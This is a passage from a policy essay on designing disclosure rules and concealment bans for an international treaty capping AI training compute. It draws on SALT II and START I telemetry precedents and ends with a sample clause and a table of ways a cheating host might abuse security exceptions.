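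Simple devices like these don't need the fastest chips, so Harack and colleagues think the two sides could make them together in older factories. The trusted cluster does need fast chips, because it has to repeat the company's work. A Chinese verifier that didn't trust Nvidia could bring Huawei chips and have the American company convert its code to run on them. But different chips round differently, so the verifier would have to accept looser matches, which would make cheating easier to hide. Imitating the Nvidia chips exactly in software would avoid that, but one of Baker's interviewees estimated that it would take around 10,000 times the original computation.

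## Writing a disclosure rule and a concealment ban that allow security

Technical checks can limit what a verifier learns, but a treaty still needs a disclosure rule that states which facts each party must disclose and which it may withhold. That rule has to match the concealment ban. If the disclosure rule lets a company withhold information about the room where it stores its weights, but the concealment ban forbids it to hide that room from foreign intelligence, the disclosure rule gives the company very little protection.

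### Four ways to draw the line

Drafters can separate what a party must disclose from what it may withhold by type of fact, level of detail, recipient or time.

| Line drawn by | Example | How it fails alone |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fact | Declare training compute but not storage sites | One type covers both harmless and dangerous facts |
| Level of detail | Name the campus but not the room | Rough facts add up, and can hide a small violation |
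| Recipient | Tell the treaty body but not the public | The recipient may be the thief |
| Time | Report a run six months late, or only if a suspicion arises | The verifier may learn too late, and a cheat can destroy records |

Officials would find it easiest to apply a rule that sets what can be withheld by type of fact, but such a rule is too blunt. Exempting storage sites altogether would keep the room secret, but it would also hide the country, which a verifier needs to know to check a ban on transfers. Setting the limit by level of detail, from country down to network address, solves that problem. However, someone could still combine imprecise facts to infer a more precise one. In the earlier example, five rounded monthly figures were enough to date a training run to within a day or so.

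START I, whose text appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, required the two sides to share some information with each other that they could not make public. Each side could publish the numbers of weapons that the two had listed, but not the coordinates and site diagrams. An annex reproduced in the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* likewise forbids the receiving side to publish missile test data. Such rules do not protect the information from a rival that receives it under the treaty.

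Delaying disclosure works for facts that soon lose their value, such as the existence of an unreleased model, but not for building plans. It can also defeat the purpose of verification. If a company reported the 74-day run in the worked example six months after finishing it, the verifier would learn of the run more than eight months after it began. A rule could instead require disclosure only after a trigger, such as a mismatch between a company's declaration and its chip records. An honest company would then rarely have to disclose anything, but a spy could invent a mismatch to force a disclosure.

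The lines work better together. When the company in the example finishes its run, it could tell the treaty body at once that the total is above 10²⁵ FLOP and below the cap. It would also hand over a commitment to both the exact figure and the run's log. It would open the log only if the chip records did not match what it had reported, and then only to a small joint team on its own premises. The company would lose some secrecy in a false alarm, but the rival's intelligence service would not automatically receive the log.

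### Control over what inspectors collect

Rules about who receives information, and when, depend on what happens to that information after it leaves the host. Daley, in War on the Rocks, addresses a concern that Vaynman calls demonstrable control over collected information. A state that fears spying needs more than a promise that inspectors will ignore information unrelated to their task. Daley proposes filterability, which requires the monitoring system to separate the finding on compliance from everything else and lets the host check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

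The host can check fairly well what verifiers collect by receiving an identical copy of everything that leaves the site. If a treaty let the monitoring equipment at a campus send 1 kilobyte a day, a year's output would be about as long as a short novel, and the host's staff could read all of it. The messages would need a fixed format, because a 256-bit decryption key is only 32 bytes and a spy could hide one in free text.

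Checking what the monitors keep is harder. A host could audit the treaty body's archive, but an audit cannot prove that nobody had already copied a file. Once information reaches a rival's intelligence service, the host cannot check who else sees it. The unfiltered sharing in the MIRI draft would make this part of filterability impossible. Drafters should therefore put most of the filtering at the point of collection.

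Daley concedes that nobody knows whether monitoring of large clusters could meet this standard against a hostile state. The standard also applies only to channels that the host has agreed to. A concealment ban concerns what a rival learns with its own intelligence tools.

### Encrypted missile tests under SALT II

The closest precedent for a concealment ban that allows security is the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979). It allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry) differed from the older model's by more than 5 per cent.

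The United States checked such limits partly by intercepting telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), a test usually used 40 to 60 channels. Telemetry could also reveal a missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit, so the same signals carried both military secrets and evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union had encrypted some channels since the mid-1970s.

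For several years, the US government did not let its negotiators mention telemetry encryption, for fear of revealing what American intelligence could intercept. It did not ask for a complete ban, because the negotiators expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The two sides eventually agreed that each could encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty.

They did not list the measurements that had to stay readable. Before the signing, American officials quoted in *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* feared that this omission would let Moscow go on withholding key information about new missiles. In *Engineer Memoirs*, an American negotiator calls the compromise a "Catch 22". He says Moscow promised not to encrypt data that the treaty's provisions covered, then refused to write the provisions Washington wanted. He disliked the treaty for many other reasons,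 but negotiators who viewed it more favorably also conceded that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a "judgment call".

The dispute became most serious over the SS-25, a mobile missile that the Soviet Union began testing in 1983. The Soviets described it as a permitted update of the old SS-13. The Americans calculated that its throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the allowed difference. The Soviet chief of staff replied that they had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's. Readable telemetry might have helped settle the question, but American officials said that the Soviets encrypted this missile's telemetry more heavily than any other's. When the United States complained, a Soviet official asked which data it could not collect. The United States refused to answer because doing so would have revealed the limits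 of its listening equipment.

Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* listed the encryption among four Soviet violations of SALT II. The Los Angeles Times (1986) carried the opposite view, that encryption had made verification harder without preventing it, since Washington could still publish the number of SS-25s in service. That is a good argument about limits on numbers, but a count of missiles doesn't show how much each can carry, known as its throw-weight. Washington had the better case on throw-weight, but the treaty gave it no way to prove it without exposing its own methods.

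Better wording might not have saved the agreement. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, and Reagan ended American observance of it in 1986. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, thought the Soviet Union had increased its encryption once it became clear that the United States would not ratify the treaty.

### How START I changed the rule

In 1991 the two governments reversed the default with START I, which required the side testing a missile to broadcast all the measurements it took on board. The treaty banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and the storage of data in recoverable capsules. Each side could exempt up to eleven test flights a year. Officials no longer had to judge whether a scrambled channel impeded verification, because scrambling was forbidden except on the exempt flights.

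The *Protocol on Telemetric Information* narrowed the exceptions further. It allowed encryption mainly on tests of retired types of missile, and only for data about the front section, which carries the warheads, after it had separated. A side could never encrypt data about the rocket stages or the mechanism that released the warheads. Each side also had to hand over tapes within 65 days of a flight, with the information needed to interpret measurements of acceleration, stage separation times and warhead release times. It could withhold the names and conversion factors for other measurements.

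Together, these provisions used all four kinds of line. They distinguished data about the stages from data about the warheads, set the precision of the acceleration figures, forbade publication and allowed a delay. New START, the 2010 successor, dropped the throw-weight limit that had required this disclosure, and the exchange fell to telemetry from no more than five launches a year.

START I also dropped the word "deliberate" from SALT II's general ban on concealment, because it had invited arguments about motive. The new treaty instead exempted particular practices, such as covering missiles at their bases and sheltering them from the weather. In return, each side could ask the other to display mobile missiles or bombers in the open, up to seven times a year and without giving a reason. The host had to begin the display within 12 hours, with the roofs of the missile shelters open.

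The side testing a missile decided what to measure. This was tolerable because engineers who measured too little would learn too little from an expensive test. The same freedom would work badly for AI, because a company hiding a forbidden training run could manage with very few logs. An AI treaty would therefore have to specify which records a company must create, as well as which it must disclose.

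### A rule made for two sides

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) examined an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The database contains ten clauses against interfering with national technical means (NTM) and seven bans on concealment, all in treaties between two parties.

The pattern has exceptions. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, has both kinds of clause. Its concealment ban exempts cover that is part of normal training, maintenance or operations. The MIRI draft also cites similar language in the nuclear test ban treaty, which has many signatories but is not in force.

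Still, these clauses are rare in treaties with many members for a good reason. Washington and Moscow each gained something when they promised not to hide from the other's satellites. A small country that made the same promise to the United States and China would let them watch it but have little ability to watch them back. MIRI hopes nearly every state would join its agreement. Its concealment ban would be fairer if the treaty body bought satellite images and shared its findings with all members, or if the ban applied only between states with comparable intelligence services.

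### Is fixing a software flaw interference?

The MIRI draft takes its wording from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Each party promises not to interfere with other parties' NTM and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by those means. But the draft defines NTM to include cyber and signals capabilities as well as satellites. Signals collection has a long history in arms control, as the telemetry dispute shows, but cyber collection usually means breaking into someone's computer.

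Suppose an American agency has been checking for forbidden training runs by reading a Chinese laboratory's job logs through a flaw in the laboratory's storage software. The laboratory installs the manufacturer's update, and the agency loses its access. Under a literal reading of the clause, installing the update might be interference, because the agency was using a cyber capability for verification, the update stopped it, and the ban on interference, unlike the ban on concealment, does not require the act to be deliberate.

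Three arguments together make the literal reading unlikely to prevail. First, the draft protects NTM only when a party uses them in line with generally recognised principles of international law, and states disagree about whether those principles permit breaking into foreign computers. Second, "interfere" suggests an act aimed at the other side's collection, and the laboratory may not have known about the intruder. Third, the clause binds each party, meaning the state, while the article on training expressly covers companies as well. These arguments are weaker if the Chinese government found the intruder itself and ordered its laboratories to close the gap, as a competent security service would.

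Leaving out companies also weakens the concealment ban. A company that hid a cluster on its own initiative might not breach the ban, though its government would still have failed to declare the cluster as required.

In practice, the agency would probably not complain, because a complaint would reveal how it had got in. A bigger danger is that the definition would let a state caught inside a laboratory's network claim that it had been verifying the treaty. Access that exposes job logs may also lead to the weights or their decryption key. Drafters should take "cyber" out of the definition. States would still hack each other, but no treaty clause would protect them.

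### Hard cases

The meaning of "deliberate concealment" remains unclear even without cyber collection. An agreed statement in SALT II defined it as action taken deliberately to hinder or impede verification. Under that definition, a company that encrypts its weights to stop thieves is not engaging in deliberate concealment. The MIRI draft omits the definition, and its wording could also cover anything a party hides on purpose that impedes verification, whatever the motive.

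Encryption is the easiest case if the treaty protects only observation from outside. Satellites can't read a file whether or not it is encrypted.

It is harder to write a rule for shielded buildings. RAND recommends protection against eavesdropping for the most sensitive sites, and metal-lined walls can stop chips from leaking radio signals that a verifier might have used to tell what the chips were doing. But the walls don't hide the power lines or the heat from the cooling system, so a treaty could allow shielding while requiring both to remain observable. A roof built to hide the cooling equipment would be hard to justify, since it would obstruct satellites much more than thieves.

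A company might also move copies of its weights between sites, so that a stolen address soon goes out of date. START I similarly let the host move its mobile missiles, but required it to base them in restricted areas of no more than 5 square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. A company could likewise rotate its copies among a few declared campuses. Moving a file, unlike moving a missile, may leave a copy behind, so the company would have to show that it had erased the old one.

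A honeypot is a false target, such as a worthless 2-terabyte file with a tempting name, that alerts the security team when someone opens it. A foreign agency might mistake the file for an undeclared model and accuse the host of cheating. The parties to SALT II faced a related problem, because missiles can carry decoys and other devices that help warheads get past defences. They agreed that testing these devices did not count as concealment.

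Whether withholding information breaches a treaty can depend on what the treaty restricts. Withholding staff names, for example, does not impede verification of a cap on training compute. But under a research ban, a company that removed its researchers' names from papers and public profiles would make compliance much harder to verify.

### A sample clause

A clause that allowed ordinary security could read as follows:

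1. Each party shall keep the facts listed in Annex A open to verification. It shall not conceal them, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to conceal them, except as paragraph 2 permits.
2. A party may protect weights, training code, networks and staff against theft, even if this hides a fact in Annex A, provided that it does so at a declared site, tells the treaty body what general kind of protection it uses, and supplies substitute evidence of the hidden fact.
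3. Up to seven times a year, a party may name a site and request that evidence without giving a reason. The host shall supply it within 12 hours, from records and instruments already in place.
4. Repairing a software flaw, changing a key or removing an intruder is neither concealment nor interference.
5. A host that does not supply the evidence shall switch off the chips concerned until it does.

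For a cap on training, Annex A might list the number of chips at each large campus, its power use, the speed of the links between groups of chips, and the total compute of each large run, to the precision needed to compare it with the cap. Listing the facts avoids a repeat of the SALT II argument over what impedes verification. A host would tell the treaty body that it had a shielded room, but not how it had built the room.

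The exception covers future security measures as well as existing ones. The 1972 interim agreement on missiles, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text*, had a narrower exception. Its concealment ban did not require changes to "current" construction and overhaul practices. A similar clause for AI would cover the defences companies already have but not the stronger ones they still need to build.

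Paragraph 3 borrows the display requests from START I. A party need not explain its doubts, so it would not have to reveal what its intelligence services can or cannot see. Washington would have had to reveal this in the SS-25 dispute. Paragraph 5 adapts the MIRI draft's rule that chips must be off if the available checks cannot give enough assurance. Under the draft, the technical body decides whether the assurance is enough, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either could keep its own chips running. The sample clause therefore makes the consequence automatic.

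### What a cheat could do with the exception

A cheat would try to pass off a violation as a security measure. The host should therefore owe different evidence for each measure.

| Security measure | Possible abuse | Substitute evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Describing an undeclared model as a backup of a declared one | A match with the declared model's commitment, checked on trusted machines at the host's site |
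| Shielded room | Hiding extra chips, or using declared chips for a forbidden run | Power and network readings from outside the room, and recomputation of sampled jobs |
| Moving copies | Leaving a copy behind or sending one abroad | A sealed log of moves, and witnessed erasure of the old drive |
| Decoy files | Calling a real model a decoy | A commitment to each decoy, made when the company created it |
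| Unnamed staff | Leaving people on a banned project off the list | A numbered list with sealed names, some of which the verifier opens at random |

The shielded room shows why one kind of evidence may not be enough. Suppose a declared campus has 200,000 chips and the host secretly adds the 20,000 it needs for the run in the worked example. Power use would rise by about a tenth, which a good meter would detect. If the host used 20,000 of the declared chips instead, power use might not change, and the verifier would need recomputation to find out what those chips were doing.

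Records made after a request are very weak evidence, because 12 hours is long enough to write a false log. The host should file commitments to its logs on a fixed schedule, perhaps every day, so that it cannot rewrite them later. Commitments to decoys work the same way. If an intelligence service found a suspicious file, the host could open the commitment for that file alone and show that it had registered the file as a decoy months earlier. A cheat could register a real model as a decoy too, so the host would also have to let trusted machines try to run the file.

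Seven requests a year would catch few cheats without other evidence. If a company has ten campuses and runs a forbidden job at one of them for 74 days, seven requests at random times and places have about a 13 per cent chance of reaching that campus during the run. A verifier would need 113 requests for a 90 per cent chance. Governments are unlikely to settle the number by calculation. Daley recalls that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven, and both figures were political judgements. Requests are most useful when intelligence or an odd instrument reading suggests where to look.

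A host might also claim an emergency. START I let a side cancel a display because of circumstances beyond its control, and the other side kept the right to request another. Under an AI treaty, a cheating host could report a cyber attack whenever it received a request, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the attack was real. One remedy is to allow a single short postponement while sealed instruments keep recording, and to switch off the chips if the host asks for a second. This would sometimes punish an honest company under attack, but the shutdown would end as soon as the company produced the evidence.

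The verifier could also abuse the clause by making repeated requests about the same building to study its defences. START I limited each side to two display requests a year for any one base. A similar limit would hamper a spy, but a cheat would know that, after the second request, nobody could ask about that campus again until the next year. The power and network readings would therefore have to continue all year, whether or not anyone asked for them.
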